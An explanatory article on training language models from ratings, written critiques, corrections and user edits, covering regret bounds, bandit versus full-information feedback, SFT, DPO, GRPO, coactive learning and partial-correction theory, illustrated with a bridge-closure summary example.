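# Written critiques and corrections as training feedback for language models

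## What ratings, critiques and corrections tell a learner

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers use feedback on the model's answers to make them more useful. The most common feedback is a rating, either a number or a verdict of right or wrong. The people and programs that judge answers can often also point to a mistake, explain it, correct it, or write a better answer. Researchers study critiques and corrections mainly because this extra information might let a model learn from fewer attempts.

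### One flawed summary

Suppose a model has to summarise a short news report. According to the report, a town council voted on 12 March to close a bridge for repairs until autumn, and a free ferry will run in the meantime. The model writes: "The council voted on 21 March to close the bridge until autumn." This summary gets the date wrong and leaves out the ferry.

A reader might give this summary a scalar rating of 5 out of 10. The rating applies only to this response and doesn't show whether the problem is the date, the length or the tone, so the model can only guess which other summaries would have been better.

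The reader might instead underline "21 March", which also casts doubt on the many other summaries with that date. But the underlining does not give the right date, and it cannot show that the summary leaves out the ferry, because a reader can only underline words that are there.

A critique can cover both faults: "The vote was on 12 March, and you left out the free ferry." This counts against every summary that has the wrong date or omits the ferry. It gives no basis for ranking the summaries that get both points right, which may be one sentence or three, plain or formal.

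The reader might instead change only "21" to "12". This edit gives the learner a specific response that is better than the model's, but not the best possible one, because it still leaves out the ferry. The learner has to work out why the new version is better, which is easy here because only one number changed, but would be harder with ten changes.

Finally, the reader might write a corrected response: "On 12 March the council voted to close the bridge for repairs until autumn; a free ferry will run meanwhile." This gives the learner one answer offered as fully right, but it doesn't identify any of the many other good summaries or show whether the added words "for repairs" were necessary or a matter of taste.

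The example suggests some caution about ranking ratings, critiques and corrections on a single scale from poor to rich, because the critique applies loosely to a vast number of responses while the rewrite specifies one response exactly. Theorists have, however, ranked some kinds of feedback by how hard a learning problem each leaves.

### Bandit feedback, full information and regret

Theorists treat the model as a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over responses $y$. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the aim is a policy with high expected reward. Training from human ratings normally assigns one reward to a whole response. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this makes it resemble a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

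*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the standard definitions of bandit feedback and full information. In each round, a learner picks one of $k$ actions. It observes only that action's payoff under *bandit feedback*, and the payoffs of all $k$ actions under *full information*. For the summariser, full information would be a score for every summary it could have written.

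*Regret* measures what the learner loses along the way. If $y_t$ is the response in round $t$ and $y_t^*$ is the best possible response to that round's prompt, then over $T$ rounds

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(x_t,y_t^*)-r(x_t,y_t)\big].$$

If a model's three summaries score 5, 8 and 10, and the best summary would have scored 10 each time, the model's regret is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7. Many authors divide by $T$ and report the average, and some, including Hartline, compare the learner with the best single action in hindsight. In Hartline's setting, the upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions under full information, and with roughly the square root of the number of actions under bandit feedback.

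Regret matters for overseeing AI when no small set of decisions can do much damage and further training can correct mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on such a setting. Developers can keep training the system while it works, and a bound on regret limits the total harm. The argument needs feedback that rewards the right behaviour, so wrong feedback undermines it.

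Much feedback falls between bandit feedback and full information. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a model in which the actions are points in a graph, and choosing one also reveals the payoffs of the points joined to it. The model reduces to bandit feedback when no points are joined and to full information when every pair is. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains a more general model, partial monitoring, in which the feedback can be any message. This model is general enough to include written critiques.

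*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gives a separate model for edits. It assumes that the user answers the learner's response $y_t$ with an object $\bar y_t$ such that $U(x_t,\bar y_t)>U(x_t,y_t)$, where $U$ is the user's utility and corresponds to $r$ above. The learner never sees a value of $U$ and finds out only that $\bar y_t$ is better than $y_t$. Because the user chooses $\bar y_t$, it may be a response the learner would never have tried.

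### Too many responses to try

A learner on bandit feedback can try every action when there are ten, but a language model has too many possible outputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, roughly the length of the bridge summary. Most are gibberish, as *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) points out. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) observe that without further assumptions, a learner would have to search the whole space to find a near-optimal policy.

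We can further assume that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on sensible text, so the important quantity is how often it produces a good response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage. If the model produces a best response with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ tries on average to produce one. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the basic training update is zero for any batch without a correct response. If the model writes a fully correct bridge summary once in 1,000 tries, about 1.6% of batches of 16 will contain one, and the model learns nothing from the others.

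A model that starts with good coverage can lose it during training. Huang and colleagues built a worst case by hand in which the starting model finds a best response within about six tries on average. REINFORCE, the simple algorithm that GRPO (described below) is based on, then drives the probability of that response to nearly zero while average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. The same paper proves that a modest change avoids this problem. The penalty for drifting from a reference policy should use a recent version of the policy as the reference, updated from time to time, instead of the original model.

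Responses share features, so a rating of one also gives a learner information about others like it. A learner that deliberately seeks out informative responses can therefore, in principle, manage with far fewer ratings. Foster and colleagues show that this does not remove the computational burden. For the class of policies they study, an algorithm must still sample more responses, up to a cap, when good responses are rarer under the starting model.

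A critique can address this problem. After reading one that mentions the date and the ferry, the model may write a correct summary on its next try, when it would have needed hundreds of tries without the critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give this as a reason to train on revisions, the new responses a model writes after reading a critique.

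### SFT, DPO and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a given target response. For a prompt $x$ and a target $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\pi(y\mid x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The target can be the reader's rewrite or the model's own revision. Song and colleagues describe a version that uses revisions. The model sees the critique when it writes the revision $y$, but training raises $\log\pi(y\mid x_0)$ only for revisions that earn reward, where $x_0$ is the original prompt without the critique. The hope is that the model's first attempts will then be as good as its revisions. Plain SFT doesn't use the flawed first response, and it treats every token of the target alike, whether or not the reader changed it.

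Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs: a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They show that one can skip the usual step of fitting a separate model of $r$ and minimise, averaged over pairs,

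$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before this stage of training, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to it. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly where the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. The model usually writes both responses and a person picks one. If a person edits the model's response instead, the edited version becomes $y_w$ and the original becomes $y_l$, so nobody has to choose between two responses.

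Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from scores. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, each receives a score $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each step and usually penalizes drift from a reference policy. If one of four summaries is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the correct summary and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the scores produce no update. Usually a single score covers the whole response, so every token shares the same advantage, and training on a failed summary makes the correct phrase "to close the bridge" less likely along with the wrong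 date.

### Content, use and accuracy

Discussions of rich feedback often conflate how much information the feedback contains, how much of that information the training method uses, and whether it is correct.

According to Song and colleagues, a right-or-wrong reward gives a learner a single bit of information per response, a full demonstration gives the most, and text feedback falls in between. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* illustrates what a rating leaves out with a judge who likes a cake's ganache and wants more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". However, part of a critique's benefit may come simply from knowing that the first answer was wrong. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) took problems that trained models had failed in all four attempts and asked for a revision after a bare verdict, a verdict with the final answer, or a step-by-step evaluation.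 All three kinds of critique led to some successful revisions, even the bare verdict.

A training method can also discard information in the feedback. If the reader's remark about the ferry is converted to a 5 before training begins, the model never sees what the remark said. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders methods by how much of the language they keep. At one end, the model trains with the whole critique in view. Further along, critiques are used only to select which responses to keep as training examples, or are reduced to a score for each step of reasoning. At the far end, only a single preference between two responses remains. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) belongs near the first end because it trains a policy directly on the words, though even then the policy may not use them. Song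 and colleagues point out that if training only rewards good answers over several turns of conversation, the objective would still be well defined with meaningless tokens in place of the critique, and the model might learn to ignore it.

A critique can also contain factual errors. If the reader misremembers and writes that the vote was on 13 March, the critique teaches a false date, which a score of 5 would not have done. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with full critiques in view may learn to follow them indiscriminately, so the methods that preserve the most information are also the most exposed to its errors. *EnGRICH* (2026) raises a related concern that training critics only on their final verdicts may reinforce unreliable critiques that happen to end in the correct judgement.

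Feedback can be useful without being right every time. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this with web searches by moving to the top of each ranking the results that users had clicked. According to human assessors' ratings, the new ranking was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%, with no difference on the rest.

### Origins

Learning from corrections is older than today's language models. In 2012, Shivaswamy and Joachims gave the example of machine translation, in which a user fixes parts of a translated page and the system can learn from the fixes even though nobody has supplied a perfect translation.

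Research on language models first focused mostly on compressed feedback. According to Tayal and colleagues, it built on a 2017 method for learning from human preferences, which OpenAI's InstructGPT applied at scale in 2022 by training on rankings of responses. That same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had models evaluate outputs against written principles. In 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion used written critiques to improve answers without changing the model's weights. Also in 2023, Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on answers refined in response to feedback, but left the feedback out of the training examples. ALT, a 2024 method, included the feedback so that the model could learn how a critique leads to a correction.

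## Proofs about the value of a corrected answer

A corrected response is most informative when each prompt has exactly one right answer, because the correction also shows that every other answer is wrong and so amounts to full information. Suppose a model has to file each customer complaint under one of 1,000 category codes and picks a wrong one. A reviewer can enter the right code or just mark the choice as wrong. Marking it as wrong is bandit feedback, which leaves 999 possible codes.

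### One right answer among K

Let $K$ be the number of possible labels (here the 1,000 codes), and let $H$ be a finite set of hypotheses, each a rule that assigns each input one label. Assume for now that one hypothesis in $H$ is always right. In each round, the learner can predict the label given by the largest number of remaining hypotheses, then discard the hypotheses that the feedback contradicts.

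Suppose the vote picks a wrong label and the reviewer enters the right one. The learner then keeps only the hypotheses that predicted the right label. At least as many predicted the label that won the vote, so each error removes at least half of the set. The hypothesis that is always right stays in the set, so the learner makes at most $\log_2|H|$ errors.

If the reviewer only marks the label as wrong, the learner can discard just the hypotheses that chose that label. The winning label may have as little as $1/K$ of the votes, so all we know is that after $m$ errors at most

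$$|H|\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^m\le |H|\,e^{-m/K}$$

hypotheses remain. At least one always remains, which gives $m\le K\ln|H|$.

For $K=1{,}000$ and $|H|=2^{100}$, the learner makes at most 100 errors with corrections and at most about 69,000 with right/wrong verdicts. A correction removes at least half of the hypotheses, while a verdict may remove only a thousandth of them.

The figure of 69,000 is an upper limit for one simple method. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) tightens it to $K\ln(|H|/K)+K-1$, or about 63,400. The paper also shows that against the hardest set of this size, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than about 31,000 errors. A learner that picks its predictions partly at random does better, with about $K\log_K|H|$ errors on average, or roughly 10,000. A random guess is sometimes correct, and one correct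 guess can shrink the set by a factor of $K$. An adversary can prevent a deterministic learner from ever guessing correctly, because it knows each prediction in advance.

Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compare the two kinds of feedback for any set of hypotheses $H$, finite or infinite. When some hypothesis in $H$ is always right, bandit feedback (verdicts) leads to at most $8K\ln K$ times as many errors as full information (corrections). The ratio is about $K/2$ for some sets, such as the set of all possible ways to label a finite list of inputs, where the label of one input gives no information about the others. A learner given corrections errs at most once on each input, while one given verdicts has to keep guessing and makes about 500 wrong guesses per input on average when $K$ is 1,000. Filmus and colleagues later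 removed the logarithm from the bound for learners that use randomness, so the ratio for them is at most proportional to $K$.

Usually no hypothesis in $H$ is always right, so the natural measure is regret against the best one. Daniely and Halbertal show that the ratio is then at most about $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 labels, $\sqrt K$ is about 32.

Small sets of hypotheses can avoid most of even that cost. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, prove that the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds of bandit feedback is, up to logarithmic factors,

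$$\min\left\{|H|+\sqrt T,\ \sqrt{KT\log|H|}\right\}.$$

Full information gives regret of about $\sqrt T$. If the number of hypotheses, $|H|$, is smaller than $\sqrt T$, bandit feedback also gives about $\sqrt T$, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, $K$. With 1,000 labels, 1,000 hypotheses and a million rounds, $|H| + \sqrt T$ is 2,000, while $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 31,600.

The saving is possible because only one label can be right. The algorithm of Erez and colleagues keeps a probability for each hypothesis, draws one at random in each round and predicts its label. Let $q$ be the total probability of the hypotheses that choose the predicted label. If the label is right, each of those hypotheses gets a credit of $1/q$, and otherwise no hypothesis gets any. On average, each hypothesis gets the same credit as it would under full information, but the credits are noisy because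 a correct guess with a small $q$ produces a very large one. The noise that a round adds to the regret bound is proportional to the number of labels that would have earned a reward. That number can be as high as $K$ in a general bandit problem, which leads to regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$, but it is 1 when only one label is right, which leads to $\sqrt T$. Very large credits could still change the probabilities too much, so the algorithm never lets a hypothesis's probability more than double in one round. This limit is the source of the $|H|$ term in the bound.

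The saving disappears for larger sets. Erez and colleagues describe a problem with $C$ inputs and a default label that is right a third of the time on each. On one input, another label is right two-thirds of the time, but the learner doesn't know which input or which label. If it ignores this special pair, it loses about $T/C$ in total over the times that input comes up. If it searches for the pair, it has to try about $CK$ pairs and loses something on each try. When $C$ is about $\sqrt{T/K}$, the total loss is about $\sqrt{KT}$ with either strategy. A learner that saw the right label each time would notice the special pair after its input had come up a few times.

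How much a corrected answer helps also depends on whether errors made during training count. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) considers a learner that draws its examples at random and only has to produce a good hypothesis at the end. With bandit feedback, the paper's algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples plus a fixed power of $K$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best hypothesis. A learner with full information also needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term dominates, and the ratio between the numbers of examples needed under the two kinds of feedback settles at a constant. If some hypothesis is always right, however, the ratio remains proportional to $K$.

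These results are hard to apply to language models, where $K$ is the number of possible responses. No learner can lose more than $T$ in $T$ rounds, so a bound of $\sqrt{KT}$ is uninformative once $K$ exceeds $T$. The better bounds for small sets of functions don't help either, because a language model can represent too many functions. The bound of $\log_2|H|$ for corrections doesn't depend on $K$, but it requires a single right answer.

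### Several acceptable answers

Because most requests to a language model have many acceptable answers, a corrected response gives the learner far less than full information. It shows only that one answer is acceptable, so the learner can't be sure that its own answer was wrong.

Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) prove in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that when a prompt has more than one correct answer, being shown one can be less useful than a right/wrong verdict. Their example has three possible replies, A, B and C. Under one hypothesis, B and C are acceptable on every prompt and A never is. Under every other hypothesis, A is always acceptable, along with either B or C, and which of the two varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt.

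The learner needs only one verdict on reply A. If A is acceptable, the learner can answer A every time, and if it isn't, the learner can answer B every time. Suppose instead that the learner sees only correct replies from a demonstrator who happens never to use A. Those replies are all B or C, and they don't show whether A is acceptable. The learner can't safely answer A, and it can't tell whether B or C suits a new prompt, so no number of demonstrations is enough.

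Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need many of them. If each prompt has at most $\ell$ acceptable answers, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can grow as fast as $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$. If the learner instead sees a complete list of acceptable answers for each prompt, the number of lists needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$. With three acceptable answers per prompt, halving the error rate doubles the number of lists but can multiply the number of demonstrations by eight.

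Hanneke and colleagues assume the least helpful demonstrator possible. A demonstrator who chose at random among the acceptable replies would soon use A, but a writer who sticks closely to a house style is closer to the worst case.

Telling a learner whether its own answer was acceptable, as well as showing it a correct one, recovers much of the lost information. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares a learner that sees one acceptable answer per round, one that also receives a verdict on its own answer, and one that sees the complete list of acceptable answers. All three have the same information when each prompt has a single right answer. When prompts have several and no hypothesis fits perfectly, their regret can differ greatly. For one set of three hypotheses, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, if the learner sees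 only an acceptable answer, so it never catches up with the best hypothesis. With the verdict added, regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$, though the bound also contains a factor of $\sqrt K$. With the complete list, regret for those three hypotheses stays below a constant.

This is a good reason to record, when collecting corrections, whether the original response was already acceptable. Doing so takes one extra bit per response, and that information is lost when a reviewer rewrites every response, good or bad.

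A further problem arises when answers vary in quality. The voting argument relies on discarding every hypothesis that disagrees with the correction, which is safe only if the correction is certain to be right. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) points out that when the demonstrator may fall short of the best answer, a learner can't rule out a reward function just because it scores some other answer higher. The paper gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal R|}$, where $\mathcal R$ is a finite set of candidate reward functions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, which is a large improvement over the bandit bounds. But it guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always gives the same mediocre answer, the learner can't tell from the data what a better one would be.

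### Edits that only improve

An edit to the learner's own response is different because the user reacts to what the learner just did. If the learner copies a mediocre answer, the user can improve that answer in the next round. Over many rounds, these small improvements might lead the learner to responses better than any single edit it received.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that this can happen in coactive learning, the model of edits introduced earlier. They measure an edit by how much of the gap to the best response it closes. Feedback is *strictly α-informative* if every edit $\bar y_t$ of a response $y_t$ satisfies

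$$U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big[U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. Suppose the bridge summary with the wrong date and no ferry is worth 5 to the user, and the best summary is worth 10. An edit that fixes the date and brings the value to 8 closes three-fifths of the gap. A user with $\alpha=0.1$ only has to reach 5.5, and a user with $\alpha=1$ always supplies a best response.

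Real users also make mistakes, so Shivaswamy and Joachims subtract a *slack* $\xi_t\ge 0$ from the right-hand side. With enough slack, the inequality holds for any edit, even one that makes the response worse, so the slack measures how far a user departs from the ideal.

The last assumption is that utility is linear. Each response to a prompt has a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, such as whether the dates match the source or how long the text is, and its value to the user is a weighted sum,

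$$U(x,y)=w_*\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

The learner can compute the features but doesn't know the weights $w_*$.

### The preference perceptron

The learning algorithm, which Shivaswamy and Joachims call the preference perceptron, is short. The learner starts with all its weights at zero. In each round it presents the response that scores highest under its current weights $w_t$, receives the edit, and adds the difference in features to its weights:

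$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\Delta_t,\qquad \Delta_t=\phi(x_t,\bar y_t)-\phi(x_t,y_t).$$

If the user adds the free ferry to the summary and "mentions practical alternatives" is one of the features, the weight on that feature goes up, so the learner starts to favour summaries that mention them. The algorithm doesn't use $\alpha$, the slack or any value of $U$.

The proof compares two facts about the learner's weights. The first is that they can't grow quickly. Squaring the update gives

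$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2=\|w_t\|^2+2\,w_t\cdot\Delta_t+\|\Delta_t\|^2.$$

The learner presented the response that scores highest under $w_t$, so the edit can't score higher, and the middle term is never positive. If no feature vector is longer than $R$, the last term is at most $4R^2$. The weights therefore have length at most $2R\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds.

The other fact is that every improvement pushes the weights towards $w_*$. Because utility is linear, $w_*\cdot\Delta_t$ is exactly the utility that the edit gained, and so

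$$w_*\cdot w_{T+1}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\big].$$

The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the total gain from all the edits is at most $2R\|w_*\|\sqrt T$. If edits kept gaining the same amount in every round, the total would grow in proportion to $T$ and eventually break this limit. The average gain per edit therefore has to shrink. An α-informative user can always close a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, apart from slack, so the gap itself has to shrink too. Dividing by $\alpha$ and $T$ gives the bound on average regret:

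$$\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt T}.$$

Suppose $R$ and $\|w_*\|$ are both 1, so that utilities lie between −1 and 1, and the slack is zero. To guarantee an average regret of 0.05, the learner needs 1,600 rounds if every edit is a best response ($\alpha=1$) and 160,000 if edits close only a tenth of the gap ($\alpha=0.1$). Edits that are ten times weaker thus require a hundred times as many rounds, but they still lead to the best responses eventually. Like the bound for demonstrations, this bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses.

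Developers of language models don't update the model after every piece of feedback. If the perceptron updates only once every $k$ rounds, the second term of the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt k$, so reaching the same guarantee takes $k$ times as many rounds.

In general, no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, even with perfect edits. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a problem in which each round involves a new feature and has two possible responses, the better of which is always the one the learner didn't choose. The user supplies the better response every time, but what the learner finds out about one feature doesn't help with the next. With $T$ features and a weight vector of length 1, the learner loses $2/\sqrt T$ in utility each round, which exactly matches the upper bound for $\alpha=1$.

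A learner can improve faster when the number of features is fixed and the same features recur. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) defines a version of the problem in which the user's weights have a fixed number of dimensions and the user always answers with the best available option. Each answer that differs from the learner's recommendation then confines the true weights to one side of a plane. According to *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026), some algorithms use these constraints to keep total regret growing only as the logarithm of $T$. But if a user mistakenly picks something worse than the recommendation, the learner can rule out the true weights. The perceptron learns more slowly, but a bad edit only moves its weights, and later edits can move them back.

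Shivaswamy and Joachims also tested the perceptron with simulated users, in one test using a Yahoo dataset of search results that people had rated for relevance. When the simulated edits followed a linear utility exactly, regret approached zero. It was lower at $\alpha=1$ than at $\alpha=0.1$, but by much less than the factor of ten in the bound. An edit that has to close at least a tenth of the gap often closes far more, so the bound overstates the regret from weak editors.

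### Biased edits

The slack term in the bound doesn't shrink with time. If the slack averages 0.02 per round, the bound never falls below $0.02/\alpha$. That floor is 0.02 when $\alpha=1$ and 0.2 when $\alpha=0.1$.

This floor arises when each of a user's edits does some good and a fixed amount of harm. For example, the user might fix a fault but also add a stock phrase that makes the text slightly worse. If the gap to the best response is $g$, the edit gains $\alpha g$ and loses $b$. The learner improves until $g$ falls to $b/\alpha$, where the gain and loss cancel and further edits no longer improve the response on balance. With $b=0.02$, a bold editor with $\alpha=1$ can bring the learner to within 0.02 of the best response, while a timid editor with $\alpha=0.1$ can only bring it to within 0.2.

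Random mistakes in a user's edits do less damage than systematic ones. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a version of the bound that requires an edit to help only on average over the user's possible actions, so an especially good edit in one round can offset a harmful one in another. This works only when the response can be improved. If the response is already the best one, any change makes it worse and no possible edit can offset the harm, so a user who sometimes changes such responses always adds some slack to the bound.

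In the simulations, regret levelled off above zero even without an added bias when the simulated user ranked search results by the human ratings themselves, which no linear function of the features fits perfectly. The perceptron still had lower regret over most of the run than a ranking support vector machine, a standard method at the time. The perceptron took about 30 minutes of computing, while the support vector machine took about 20 hours.

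### The role of linear utility

The proof uses linearity to sum the gains from separate edits into a single product, $w_*\cdot w_{T+1}$. Without that step, the learner might learn nothing from an improvement to one summary that applies to the next.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) presents a single method for robots to learn from many kinds of correction, including a push on the steering, a choice between two paths or a remark such as "avoid doors". The method turns each correction into a loss function and minimises the sum of the losses. If each correction is a step in the right direction, much as in coactive learning, and some setting of the learner's weights gives almost no total loss, then total regret grows as $\sqrt T/\alpha$, whatever form the corrections take.

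The assumption about total loss fails for coactive edits, so the general argument gives a bound that grows in proportion to $T$, which guarantees nothing. Schmittle and colleagues recover the $\sqrt T$ rate only by returning to the perceptron proof and using the policy's linearity.

Any utility function is linear if every prompt-response pair has its own feature, so linearity alone is a very weak assumption. But the weight vector then becomes very long. Suppose there are $n$ prompts, each with one right answer worth 1, and all other answers are worth 0. The weight vector has length $\sqrt n$, and after $n$ rounds of perfect corrections the bound on average regret is 2, even though the largest possible regret is 1. So the bound is useful only if a weight vector of moderate length, over features shared across many prompts, explains what users want. Whether this holds for summaries, code or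 medical advice is an empirical question.

Features can also be missing. Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017), in *Coactive Critiquing*, consider a learner that knows only some of the features its user cares about. In their example, a travel planner suggests Central Park and the user changes it to the Museum of Modern Art. The reason is that the user prefers to be indoors in winter, but the planner has no feature for that. Teso and colleagues write $\eta_t$ for the part of an edit's gain that comes from missing features, and show that it enters the bound next to the slack:

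$$\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\xi_t+\eta_t)+\frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt T}.$$

Even with a perfectly honest and careful editor, the learner's regret can stay above some minimum level if the learner can't represent the reasons for the edits. Overly cautious editing raises that minimum, just as it magnifies the effect of bias.

Their remedy is to ask the user why the edit is better. The answer, "I prefer indoor activities during winter", becomes a new feature, which removes its contribution from $\eta_t$. Since answering takes effort, the algorithm asks only when no weights on its current features can account for all the edits so far. This test can't distinguish a missing feature from a careless edit, so a careless user might face a question every round, although Teso and colleagues didn't run into this in practice. The critique changes what the learner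 can represent, which further edits could not do. The algorithm needs an interface that turns the user's words into a feature.

The coactive bound doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the model learns its own features during training and samples its responses, whereas the perceptron picks the highest-scoring of all possible responses. A later section covers separate bounds for fine-tuning on user edits, alongside the experiments. Proofs about written critiques replace the assumption of linear utility with conditions on a quantity called the transfer eluder dimension.

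### When the editor chooses what to fix

An editor may fix only one of several faults in a long response. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, study this case without assuming linear utility. The learner gives an answer with $c$ parts. The expert accepts the answer if every part is right, and otherwise picks one wrong part and corrects it. In their example, a biologist corrects a family tree of six species by saying only that the dolphin and the whale belong together, apart from the zebra.

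The expert corrects only parts that the current hypothesis gets wrong, and chooses freely among those. So the training examples aren't a random sample of the cases the learner will meet, which standard theory assumes they are. An expert who always corrects the most obvious fault might never mention the subtler ones.

Dasgupta and Luby show how much the choice of which error to correct can matter. Suppose the learner has to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, above which every item counts as positive. The true cut-off is 0, so every item is positive, but the learner starts with a cut-off of 1. In each round it labels the same 100 evenly spaced items, and the expert corrects the most glaring error, which is the highest item with a negative label. Each correction moves the cut-off down by one step. Halving the error therefore takes 50 rounds, whereas correcting randomly chosen items would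 take only a few. An expert who corrected the lowest wrong item would fix nearly everything in one round, because every item above it must then be positive too.

Fixing the worst mistake first is what a sensible editor would naturally do, and in this example it is the least informative choice. Even so, there is a limit to the damage. Dasgupta and Luby prove that whatever rule the expert follows, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner finds a hypothesis that gets at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of whole answers wrong within a number of rounds of order

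$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

The proof works because an expert can't leave a fault uncorrected forever. The learner always uses a hypothesis that agrees with every correction so far, so it doesn't repeat a fault that the expert has fixed. Once the glaring faults in one kind of answer are gone, the expert has to correct a subtle one or accept the answer, and can accept it only if nothing is wrong. Over time the corrections cover every part of every common kind of answer, even though no single round is a random sample. Dasgupta and Luby also construct a case in which the learner needs about this many rounds, up to a factor of $\log c$.

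With 20 parts per answer, $2^{100}$ hypotheses, a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of failure, the exact formula gives about 118,000 rounds. A variant of the algorithm keeps each hypothesis for many rounds before replacing it. It may need about twice as many rounds, but it changes its hypothesis at most 80 times, which would suit a model that takes a lot of compute to retrain.

The theorem assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. The most dangerous mistake would be accepting a faulty answer, because the learner treats acceptance as proof that all $c$ parts are right. If a tired expert accepts a bridge summary that leaves out the ferry, the learner discards every hypothesis that would have mentioned it, including the correct one.

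## Proofs about the value of a written critique

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, while fifty words of criticism take hundreds of bits to write down. Advocates of critiques often argue from this that a critique teaches a model hundreds of times as much. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) make the same point in *Feedback Descent* about preference pairs, which give at most one bit each.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to a model, applies this arithmetic to a whole training run. Supervised learning provides a number of bits proportional to the length of each example, while reinforcement learning provides about one bit per response, or about 320,000 bits for 10,000 maths problems with 32 responses each. In reinforcement learning, training an add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers matched the results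 of training all 8 billion of the model's own. In supervised training, the smallest add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind. Scores therefore seem to put little information into a model, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra information in supervised training was useful.

### Information about the best response

The length of a critique is a poor measure of how much information it gives the learner about which response is best. Suppose one of 1,000 responses is best and the learner considers them all equally likely. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits, and no critique can remove more than that, however long it is. "The date is wrong" removes as much uncertainty as a full paragraph making the same point, and a page of comments that would fit any of the 1,000 responses removes none.

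A right-or-wrong score carries far less than one bit of information when the result is predictable. If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 tries, each score carries about 0.011 bits on average.

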